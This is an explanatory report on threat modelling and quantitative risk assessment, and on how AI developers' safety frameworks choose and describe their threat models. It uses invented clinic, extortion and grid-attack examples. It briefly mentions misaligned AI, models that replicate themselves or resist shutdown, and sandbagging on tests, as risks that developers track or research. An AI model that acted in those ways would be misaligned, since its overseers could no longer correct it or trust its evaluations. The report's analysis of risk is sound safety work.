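# AI developers' threat models and quantitative risk assessment

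## What threat models and quantitative risk assessments are

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, try to work out in advance how their models could contribute to a catastrophe. They often consider biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against the intentions of the people in charge. A threat model describes how such a harm could happen, including who or what could cause it and by which steps, and states which cases the analysis leaves out. A quantitative risk assessment gives numerical estimates of how likely the harm is, how large it would be, and how uncertain both figures are. Threat modelling comes from computer security, and quantitative risk assessment comes from engineering, especially aerospace and nuclear power. AI developers use terms from both fields.

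### Threat modelling in computer security

Suppose a small clinic runs a website where patients book appointments and read their test results. All figures given for the clinic below are invented. A program on the clinic's server takes requests from patients' and employees' browsers and fetches records from a database. Every night the program copies the database to an encrypted disk in a cupboard.

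A security engineer who models the threats to this system starts by listing its assets, the things worth protecting: the records, the site's operation, and the log of who has read what. The engineer then lists the adversaries, such as a criminal who would sell the records and an employee who is curious about a neighbour. The engineer may decide to ignore foreign intelligence services because a clinic could not keep one out, and should record that decision.

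The next step is to draw a diagram. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes the kind that Microsoft's engineers drew, with symbols for outside people and systems, running code, stored data and the flows between them. The engineers also added trust boundaries, where the two sides have different levels of privilege. In the clinic, one such boundary runs between the public internet and the server program. Anyone can send a booking request across it, and the program that receives the request can read every record.

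A checklist helps the engineer to search the diagram for threats. STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended to all of Microsoft's product teams, has six headings, and the clinic offers an example for each:

- Spoofing: a stranger logs in as a doctor.
- Tampering: someone alters a test result.
- Repudiation: an employee reads a neighbour's file and denies it, and no log proves otherwise.
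- Information disclosure: records leak.
- Denial of service: the site goes down.
- Elevation of privilege: a patient's account acquires an administrator's powers.

Engineers at Microsoft later applied the list to each element of the diagram, so that people without much security training could get repeatable results. But the list has gaps. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a chapter from a University of Wisconsin course, gives the example of a medical device whose faulty configuration injures a patient. STRIDE has no category for bodily harm. At the clinic, an altered allergy record would count as tampering, but the list would not prompt anyone to consider whether a patient could die as a result.

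STRIDE sorts threats by kind but does not trace the steps of an attack. For that, engineers can use an attack tree, which Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal stands at the root, and the branches are ways to reach it. Some branches are alternatives (OR), while others are steps that the attacker must complete together (AND). A tree for the clinic, with the attacker's costs at the ends of the branches, could look like this:

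- Copy the clinic's records (any one of these):
  - Log in as the administrator (either one):
    - Trick the administrator into revealing a password: $500
    - Bribe the administrator: $20,000
  - Exploit a flaw in the server program: $5,000
  - Use the backup (both):
    - Steal the disk: $1,000
    - Obtain the encryption key: $3,000

An OR branch costs as much as its cheapest option, and an AND branch costs the sum of its steps. The cheapest attack on the clinic therefore costs $500. If the clinic adds a second login check that raises the cost of the password trick to $6,000, the cheapest attack becomes stealing the backup, at $4,000, and spending more on logins would not raise that figure. Schneier made a similar point about PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Its users worried about the length of their encryption keys, although an attacker could far more easily record what they typed.

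Which branches matter depends on the attacker. Organised criminals, unlike most bored graduate students, will pay bribes and risk prison. Schneier's trees can also include probabilities, such as the likelihood that an attacker will try a given route, but someone has to find those probabilities first. The clinic cannot work out from a cost of $4,000 how likely a burglary is in a given year.

### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

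*Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), another chapter from the Wisconsin course, equates threat modelling with asking "what can go wrong?" and planning accordingly. Quantitative risk assessment opens with the same question and adds two more. In the definition that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

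R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

A hazard, by contrast, is a source of danger. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small on a large liner. Formally, they define a hazard by removing the probabilities from the triplets, which leaves pairs of scenarios and damages. A list of possible break-ins at the clinic, with the harm each would do, describes a hazard in this sense, however detailed it is.

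A hazard leads to harm through exposure, which is how often and how widely people or systems that can be harmed come into contact with the hazard. The clinic's website is exposed to the whole internet at all hours, while the backup disk is exposed only to people who enter the building. Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table for rail shipments of spent nuclear fuel that gives a probability for each combination of dose and number of people. For one 1,000-mile shipment, the probability that an accident gives at least one person a dose of 1,000 mr (a unit of radiation) or more is about 1 in 86,000. The probability that at least 1,000 people receive such a dose is about 1 in 380,000.

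Engineers use two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees, to build scenarios they can quantify. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews both for use on AI. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the combinations of failures that could produce it. It has the same logic as an attack tree, but its endpoints are typically failures, such as a jammed valve, rather than choices. An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and splits at each safeguard, according to whether the safeguard works.

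Take as the initiating event the theft of an employee's password, which happens at the clinic twice a year. The second login check stops nine thieves in ten. An alarm then interrupts three out of four of the large downloads that follow. Multiplication along the branches gives three outcomes:

| Outcome | Frequency per year | Loss each time |
|---|---|---|
| Login check stops the thief | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | none |
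| Thief gets in, alarm interrupts the download | 2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.15 | $10,000 |
| Thief copies all records | 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05 | $400,000 |

The expected loss is the sum of each loss multiplied by its frequency: 0.15 × $10,000 + 0.05 × $400,000, or $21,500 a year. Many people would call that figure the risk, but Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. A clinic with slightly more than two small leaks a year and no large ones would have the same expected loss, though it would never face a $400,000 loss. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a risk curve, which plots each level of damage against the chance of at least that much. The clinic's curve has two steps, with losses of $10,000 or more occurring 0.2 times a year and losses of $400,000 or more occurring 0.05 times a year. For catastrophes, the right-hand end of the curve matters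 most, and the expected loss doesn't show it.

The numbers in the table are frequencies, which Kaplan and Garrick distinguish from probabilities. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, while a probability is a degree of belief. They calibrate probability with a lottery basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

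Analysts can assign probabilities to possible frequencies. The clinic doesn't have the centuries of observations needed to measure a frequency of 0.05 a year, but its staff might be 90% confident that the true figure is below 0.2. A full statement of the risk is then a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. Where records are missing, analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and quantities from specialists.

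Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same risk curves. That is a strong claim, and it helps little where the evidence is thin and specialists weigh it differently. Critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, an American assessment of nuclear accidents, had also objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick answered that analysts should add one more entry to the list, covering every scenario they had not thought of, and estimate its probability from the fact that no such scenario had happened yet.

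### Scores, matrices and bands

Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst, distinguishes quantitative from qualitative risk assessment by the results. Quantitative analysis gives numbers for both probability and consequences, while qualitative assessment generally gives adjectives, such as a "small" risk. Threat modellers have long used methods that fall between the two, which attach numbers to judgements of rank. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, a six-step guide, starts with identifying assets and ends with rating the threats.

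DREAD, also from Microsoft, is such a rating scheme. It stands for damage, reproducibility (or reliability), exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In the version that Michael Howard and David LeBlanc published, the engineer scores each factor from 1 to 10 and takes the average. LeBlanc later explained on a Microsoft web page that this fails because a nuisance and a catastrophic flaw can get the same score. A well-known nuisance with damage 1 and every other factor 10 averages 8.2, as does a catastrophic flaw with discoverability 1 and every other factor 10. He also admitted that he could not tell a discoverability of 6 from a 7, and proposed replacing the 10-point scale with high, medium and low and letting damage dominate the result.

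Shostack complained that DREAD seemed to add numbers without defining their scales, which makes a judgement look like a calculation. Some later versions define the scales. *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), also from the Wisconsin course, uses scores from 0 to 10, each with a description, which the engineer adds up. The descriptions make the scores easier to assign consistently, but a sum of ranks still doesn't measure an amount, so nobody can convert it into dollars or deaths per year.

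A risk matrix rates likelihood and impact separately. The British government's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues use as their example of a semi-quantitative method, plots risks as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid by likelihood band and impact category. How much such a grid conveys depends on how its bands are defined. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend coarse bands for AI, such as whole orders of magnitude, because the data for exact probabilities do not exist. A band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 a year is wide, but events can still prove it wrong, which seems hard to do for a label like "medium" with no numbers attached.

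### Safety frameworks and the terms for AI

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tracks and what it does when they rise. Developers began publishing them in 2023. Wisakanto and colleagues cite early examples from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 and from Google DeepMind in 2024. Names for these policies include "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework".

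A framework can tie its safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework requires further protection. It can also refer to a risk threshold, a level of likelihood and severity of harm that somebody has declared unacceptable. Kaplan and Garrick were sceptical of using risk thresholds on their own. They argued that a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and rejects it if the same benefits are available at less risk.

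Much of the argument about AI concerns marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to the baseline risk that exists without it. Uplift is how much better a person or group performs with an AI model than without it. If AI-written messages raised the number of stolen passwords at the clinic from two a year to three, the frequency of a complete leak would rise from 0.05 to 0.075 a year, a marginal risk of 0.025 leaks a year. But this compares a world with AI models to a world with none. If the thieves could get equally good messages from a rival company's model, the marginal risk of any one model would be close to zero. A figure for marginal risk therefore means little unless its author states the comparison.

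Scholars disagree on what the central terms mean. Shostack declined to settle on one meaning of threat modelling after finding that colleagues used "threat" both for the attacker and for what might go wrong. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from hazard to harm and then estimating their likelihood and severity. They treat threat modelling as the part of risk modelling that usually involves an adversary who intends the harm, but acknowledge that other sources include threats without an adversary. Kohnfelder and Garg did so in 1999, when they defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system.

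Wisakanto and colleagues call their method probabilistic risk assessment. It involves tracing pathways from the features of an AI system to harms in society, with or without an attacker, and then placing each pathway in a band of likelihood and severity. The broader definition of threat modelling covers the first step but not the second.

The choice of definition matters most for misaligned AI systems. Such a system can cause harm that nobody intends, so on a strict reading of the narrow definition there may be no adversary and no threat to model. But Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI system can discover and exploit ways of failing that its designers did not foresee, which makes it more like an adversary than a faulty component.

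From here on, a threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, the steps by which it could happen, and the cases the account leaves out. It need not involve an adversary. A scenario is one specific sequence of events from a hazard to a harm. A risk estimate is any statement, in numbers, bands or words, of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. It counts as a quantitative risk assessment only if it is in numbers, includes their uncertainty, and is based on stated scenarios and on data or expert judgement. The clinic's table of leaks will not qualify until the staff add how unsure they are of each figure. This report uses "risk modelling" only when describing what a source contains, because some writers use the term for the scenarios alone and others for the scenarios with their estimates.

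## What a threat model settles and what it leaves open

A threat model consists mostly of conditional claims that if a certain actor had a certain ability and used it against a certain target, harm could follow by certain steps. For example, an AI developer worried about ransomware might claim that a criminal group with help from its AI model could find a flaw in a company's network, get inside, reach the important files and encrypt them for ransom. An expert could refute this claim by showing that one of the steps is impossible, but not by showing that no group has tried, because the claim is about what could happen if one did.

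A threat model also has a boundary between the cases it covers and those it leaves out. In computer security, the boundary usually runs around one system, such as a clinic's website. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI developers sometimes use "threat modelling" to refer to threats from the AI system to society at large. A society can be harmed in far more ways than a website can, so an AI developer has to leave out much more than a clinic does.

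Developers' own wording fits the conditional reading. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that distinguishes state from non-state actors and high-skill from low-skill ones, and identifies the capabilities each would need. It also quotes a scenario involving the complete compromise of a fully patched computer environment with state-of-the-art defences. These passages describe who could do harm and how, but not how likely it is.

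Even without likelihoods, a threat model can settle some practical matters. If every route to the files runs through one administrator's account, a safeguard that reliably protects the account blocks them all. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that building such a structure exposes assumptions, missing evidence and bottlenecks before anyone adds numbers. The threat model leaves open how many groups would try, how often they would succeed, how much harm each success would cause, and what might happen outside the boundary.

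A risk estimate adds these weights, but they have to apply to a specified scenario. "A 10% chance of success" means little until somebody specifies who is attempting what, and against which defences. The probabilities for later steps of an attack are also conditional. For example, the chance of encrypting the files assumes that the intruder is already inside. Touzet and colleagues therefore argue that scenarios and estimates depend on each other. An insurer can estimate burglary rates from past claims without knowing how burglars get in, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

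### Two worked examples

Both examples are illustrations with invented figures. In the first, 100 criminal groups each make an average of 0.5 extortion attempts a year. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success does $200 million of harm. The expected harm per year is the product of the four numbers:

100 groups × 0.5 attempts × 0.01 × $200 million = $100 million

Now suppose a new AI model raises the success rate to 10%. The expected harm rises to $1 billion a year, although the actors, steps and boundary stay the same. Compared with a world in which the groups have only their older tools, the marginal risk of the new model is $900 million a year. Someone who had read only the threat model could not tell which of these two cases was real. A success rate of 0.01%, with an expected harm of $1 million a year, would fit the threat model equally well.

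The total can also rise for other reasons. If the success rate stayed at 1% but 1,000 groups took part, the expected harm would again be $1 billion. The developer might then do more good by closing the groups' accounts than by helping companies strengthen their networks.

The second example is an attack that disables a country's power grid for weeks. Analysts expect it once in 1,000 years and estimate the harm at $100 billion, so the expected harm is again $100 million a year. The chances in the last row of the table are calculated by treating each attempt, and each year, as independent of the others.

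| | Extortion, 1% success | Extortion, 10% success | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected events per year | 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Harm per event | $200 million | $200 million | $100 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $100 million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Chance of at least one event in ten years | over 99% | almost 100% | about 1% |

Extortion at 1% success and the grid attack have the same expected harm but need different defences. With 50 extortion attempts a year, defenders can count how many get past each safeguard and adjust. Companies could cover their average losses by paying $100 million a year into a common fund. If they were saving for a grid attack instead, the fund would hold $1 billion after ten years, or 1% of the attack's cost. Spare equipment and manual controls that limit the damage look like a better use of the money against a grid attack. Operators would need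 them before the first attack, since there may be no smaller ones to learn from.

In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson shares Kaplan and Garrick's objection to judging risks by their expected harm. Extortion causes losses of up to $200 million more often than the grid attack does, but only the grid attack causes larger losses. Their risk curves therefore cross, and Kaplan and Garrick held that when two curves cross, one cannot readily call either risk the bigger one.

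### From "plausible" to "likely"

A threat model can show that a scenario is plausible, but a plausible scenario may still be unlikely. Mistaking plausibility for likelihood is hardest to correct when the scenario has never occurred, and vivid detail makes the mistake more tempting. Each added step can make a story more convincing, but if five steps must all succeed and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds only about 3% of the time.

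In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) examines a related pattern in debates about nanotechnology, which he calls the "mere possibility argument". In its negative version, A can lead to B, B should not happen, so nobody should do A. Hansson accepts that such arguments are sometimes sound, but he worries that people can produce an unlimited number of them, since almost any action could provoke a social conflict that ends in war.

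Hansson offers two tests for sorting arguments that some action A could lead to a bad outcome. The test of alternative causes checks whether an equally bad outcome would be just as plausible without A. The test of alternative effects checks whether A could just as plausibly lead to something good that matters at least as much. For example, the argument that an AI model which explains laboratory methods could help someone start a pandemic fails the first test if textbooks would help that person just as much. It fails the second if the model is just as likely to help doctors stop an equally serious outbreak. An argument that passes both tests deserves attention, but passing them doesn't show that a pandemic is likely.

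The opposite mistake is to conclude that something will not happen because it never has. Kaplan and Garrick treat the absence of an event as evidence, which analysts can weigh with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new information. If events occur independently at a constant average rate of φ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). Over 30 years, that chance is about 5% if the average is one event every 10 years, 74% if it is one every 100 years and 97% if it is one every 1,000 years. Thirty years without an event are therefore strong evidence against the highest rate, but they barely help distinguish between the other two.

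The calculation also assumes that the rate of events stays about the same from year to year. If AI models capable of helping an attacker have existed for only three years, then only those three years are direct evidence of the present rate. An event that now happens once every ten years on average would have a 74% chance of not happening in that time. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* questions whether probabilistic risk assessment can help an organisation respond to events without precedent.

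### From "not in our threat model" to "safe"

A threat model can exclude the most likely route to harm. Suppose a developer's threat model for biological weapons covers amateurs who use its chat service but excludes theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Thieves with the weights could run the model on their own computers without the developer's safeguards. If the true probability of an attack were 1 in 10,000 a year through the chat service and 1 in 1,000 a year through stolen weights (again, invented figures), the threat model could be correct about every case it covers and still miss about 91% of the combined risk.

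A developer can have good reasons to exclude a case from a particular analysis. Another team may be responsible for theft, or the developer may be unable to stop the thieves, just as the clinic couldn't stop a foreign intelligence service. The excluded case may still cause harm, so readers who see "out of scope" need to know who, if anyone, is dealing with it.

Nuclear engineers have met this problem. Touzet and colleagues describe a traditional method, deterministic safety analysis, in which engineers test a plant's design against a limited set of severe accidents they consider credible, such as a break in a major coolant pipe. According to the paper, engineers using this method struggled to predict sequences like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in the United States, in which equipment failures and human errors interacted. A design that can survive a broken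 pipe may still fail under a sequence of smaller failures that the engineers didn't list.

Sometimes a threat model's boundary depends on what the analysts know. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching inside wasn't risky, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Developers can try to find such cases by repeating the analysis at intervals. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides for periodic threat modelling in addition to the assessment of known risks. This can bring more cases into the threat model, but it will still miss some.

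### From a small number to a complete analysis

Suppose a company estimates that its AI model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, but describes no scenarios. Readers can't tell whether the estimate includes risks from stolen weights, whether a catastrophe means a thousand deaths or a million, or whether the risk is measured relative to a world without AI. If a rival announces one in 10,000, its model may be a hundred times as dangerous, or its analysts may have considered more routes to catastrophe. Outsiders also can't update the company's estimate when new evidence arrives about a particular step towards catastrophe, because they don't know how much that step contributed to the estimate.

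Jackson and colleagues report a concern from a workshop of 22 experts that many current risk assessment methods may give only lower bounds on risk, because their scenarios cover just a fraction of the possible routes to harm. Lower bounds can help identify the main routes or compare safeguards, but they are poorly suited to safety assurance, which depends on how high the risk could be. The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. An analyst who overestimates the risk from one familiar attack and omits three others could produce a total that is too high or too low.

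The estimate may also rest on a mistake. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson argues that a decision counts as one with known probabilities only for somebody who is certain that the experts' figures are right. Anyone less convinced should allow for error. Suppose a reader is 99% confident in the company's one in a million, but sees a 1% chance that its analysts overlooked a route that makes the real figure one in 1,000. The reader's own probability is then:

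0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The estimated risk is 11 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is mistaken. Lowering the estimate requires better grounds for trusting the analysis, since calculating the known scenarios more precisely would hardly help.

Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating all uncertainty as if the probabilities were known, as they are at a roulette table. Kaplan and Garrick's extra entry for scenarios that nobody has thought of is one way to avoid presenting a partial list as complete, but its probability is hard to judge. Critics of quantification emphasize that such lists are incomplete.

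### When a decision needs no probability

Some decisions come out the same across every probability that anyone seriously defends. A cheap safeguard is the simplest case. Suppose it costs C a year and prevents a fraction r of events that have a probability p a year and cause harm L. By expected value, it is worth buying if p × r × L is greater than C, or equivalently if:

p > C / (r × L)

For the invented grid attack, a safeguard that costs $1 million a year and prevents half of such attacks pays for itself if the probability of an attack is above 1 in 50,000 a year. Officials who disagree over whether to expect the attack once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000 can still agree to buy the safeguard, because both rates are above that threshold. They need a rough judgement of likelihood but not a precise estimate.

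Hansson's example of a sound mere possibility argument is a more extreme case. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head for fun and is about to pull the trigger when someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should heed the warning because he gives up nothing of value by putting the pistol down. Kaplan and Garrick similarly regard a risk as unacceptable if someone could reduce it at small cost.

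This reasoning depends on counting all of a safeguard's drawbacks. A filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology may be cheap to run, but it has a serious drawback if it also turns away vaccine researchers. And because people can think up plausible scenarios without end, a developer that adopted every inexpensive safeguard would eventually spend a great deal and have to start ranking them.

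A second kind of decision rests on a prohibition. Jackson and colleagues observe that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines treat some risks as intolerable in principle, not as risks for governments to reduce to an acceptable level. But a prohibition cannot require zero risk. According to Kaplan and Garrick, safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never eliminate it. A developer that promised to have no chance of contributing to a biological attack could not release anything. It can instead promise not to release a model that gives a specified kind of help to a specified kind of actor. A threat model specifies both, so the developer can apply the rule without estimating how often an attack would follow.

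Worst-case design rules also work without probabilities. To get an aircraft certified, its manufacturer must show that it can still climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. Touzet and colleagues explain that this requirement applies however rare such failures are. The American navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines are watertight and can recover from flooding, goes further by excluding probabilistic risk assessments from certification because nobody can verify them. It accepts only evidence that inspectors can verify, such as measurements and test results.

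Likelihood still affects the choice of the worst case. A rule about the failure of one engine leaves out the failure of every engine at once, presumably because that is much rarer. Once regulators have made that choice, engineers can apply the rule and get a pass or a fail. An AI developer could similarly require that no single stolen password give access to its model's weights, and check this by giving a tester one password. Rules about the model's own behaviour are harder to verify. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, and good behaviour in the laboratory may not carry over to other settings.

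Hansson thinks traditional engineering practices, such as safety margins and multiple barriers, manage uncertainty better than probabilistic analysis, which he would still keep as one tool among several. His argument is strongest for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. But a preference for barriers doesn't determine which ones to build when there isn't enough money for all of them.

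Comparing safeguards sometimes requires no agreed probability either. If two safeguards cost the same, and one blocks every route the other blocks plus one more, the one that blocks more is at least as good however likely each route is. Jackson and colleagues make the looser point that two numerical analyses may differ widely on the expected damage per year and still rank the safeguards in the same order. Agreeing on the order is enough to decide what to do first, but not how much to spend in total or whether to release the model.

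The extortion example shows when the weights are necessary. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million a year and halves the criminals' success rate. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds without it, the safeguard prevents $50 million of expected harm a year and is a poor investment. If one in ten succeeds, it prevents $500 million and is a good one. The threat model is the same in both cases, so deciding whether to adopt the safeguard requires finding out which success rate is closer to the truth.

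## How developers' safety frameworks select and describe threat models

Developers cannot estimate success rates for every imaginable route to harm, so they first have to choose which threats to study. They record that choice in their safety frameworks, which they revise often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth version since February. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, but it was still using the framework to judge a forthcoming model, Astra, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August.

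The Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks compared here date from July to September 2025. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, quotes all three in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has compared all five developers' 2025 frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for AI.

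### What each developer calls a threat model

Anthropic uses the term "threat model" in two ways in its policy. In one passage, threat models are the specific ways an AI model might pose a threat, which is close to a scenario. In another, the term is a synonym for the catastrophic risks the company assesses. The policy lists four of these risks, all broad categories. For example, "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" covers many weapons and many kinds of group.

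Anthropic can regroup the categories because they are broad. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company's August 2026 Risk Report has three threat models, one of which covers all chemical and biological weapons. A reader who only counted threat models might think Anthropic had dropped one.

OpenAI maintains one threat model for each of its "Tracked Categories", the areas of capability it monitors most closely. Each identifies specific risks of severe harm and sets corresponding capability thresholds. The published part is brief. For biology, OpenAI names an actor (a novice with basic technical training), an achievement (creating a known biological or chemical threat) and a harm (more frequent terrorist attacks), but doesn't list the steps in between.

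In the passage METR quotes, Google DeepMind first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then determines the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

Meta also starts with outcomes, one of which is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. METR quotes two "threat scenarios" that Meta lists under this outcome. In one, small groups of such people learn enough to succeed at complex chemical and biological work, and in the other, they can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures. Neither includes the release of a weapon, so each covers only part of a scenario as defined here.

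According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI applies threat modelling only to biological and chemical weapons. It worked with outside specialists to identify five critical steps towards such a weapon, and it restricts its models' help with those steps. Because xAI doesn't combine the steps into scenarios, the list shows where a model should refuse, but not whether an attacker could skip a step or complete it without AI.

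| Developer and version | What it treats as a threat model | Threats covered | What the threat model leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | A specific way a model might pose a threat, or a whole category of catastrophic risk | Non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | An assessment of the remaining risk in each Risk Report |
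| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | The risks of severe harm from one area of capability | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Capability thresholds, tests and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | The main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Capability thresholds |
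| Meta, 1.1 (July 2025) | Threat scenarios that could be enough to produce a catastrophic outcome | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Risk levels, with a halt to development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
| xAI (August 2025) | Critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon | Malicious use, loss of control | Limits on the help that models give with those steps |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews and approves the threat models. It also recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before release. If it reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs them during development.

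Anthropic's policy relies more on argument. For each threat model, staff write up the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then approve the report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. These two executives can add a threat model to a report on their own, but the threat models listed in the policy are a minimum, and removing one from the list requires the board's approval because it changes the policy.

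### From a broad search to a short list

To select threat models, developers usually begin with preliminary studies and expert consultations, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members in June 2025 included every developer in the table except xAI (Google DeepMind through Google). Analysts can then start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and look for ways AI could enable it, much as an engineer builds a fault tree. Or they can start with what a model can do and project how somebody could misuse it or how it could cause harm inadvertently. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches.

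Developers examine the candidate threat models that merit closer study by surveying experts, forecasting capabilities, studying how similar technologies turned out, and running tabletop exercises in which participants act out a crisis. They gradually narrow a broad category such as "biological weapons" to a specific scenario, such as skilled scientists developing a new pathogen, and identify the tasks AI could help with.

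The Forum names four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework. The model must increase the risk beyond what existing tools allow, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible pathway to it, and the harm must be potentially sudden or irreversible. The Forum adds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely.

OpenAI has a similar test with five criteria, all of which a risk must meet before the company tracks the capability behind it:

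- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway from frontier AI (the most capable models) to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model in the area would lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
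- Net new: nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its list of criteria. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta's criteria as plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable, so "measurable" is the only OpenAI criterion without a counterpart. Unlike the others, it depends on the state of testing as well as on the danger, so a severe threat could fail it because nobody has found a good test.

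OpenAI uses "Research Categories" for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. These include help with nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown, and sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real conditions. OpenAI says that some of these areas need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, while others do no direct harm but could undermine safeguards against the tracked risks. This division is reasonable, since a threshold would have no effect if nobody could test whether a model had reached it. But a threat's absence from the tracked list doesn't show that it is less dangerous.

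The "net new" criterion compares a world with frontier AI to one with the tools of 2021, so it doesn't matter whether a rival's model would give the same help. If it did matter, companies with equally capable models could each leave a threat off their lists by pointing to the others' models.

The severity and irreversibility criteria are harder to apply, for example to persuasion. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, but the company removed it in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI instead handles persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the most serious level in the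 first framework, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Persuasion of that strength could plausibly cause severe, irreversible harm, while slightly better advertising would not. Whether persuasion meets the criteria therefore depends on how persuasive analysts assume the model to be.

OpenAI does include harmful manipulation in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The newer document also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold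 is at least 20 times as high for deaths and at least 100 times as high for financial losses.

Where a company sets its threshold can determine whether it lists a threat. The hypothetical grid attack in the previous section would cause $100 billion of damage, which is far above the newer threshold but just short of "hundreds of billions". The extortion attacks would cause $200 million each, so they fall below both thresholds if each attack counts separately. This is true even at the higher success rate, where their expected harm per year is ten times that of the grid attack. A per-incident threshold therefore excludes frequent, moderate harms, however large their total.

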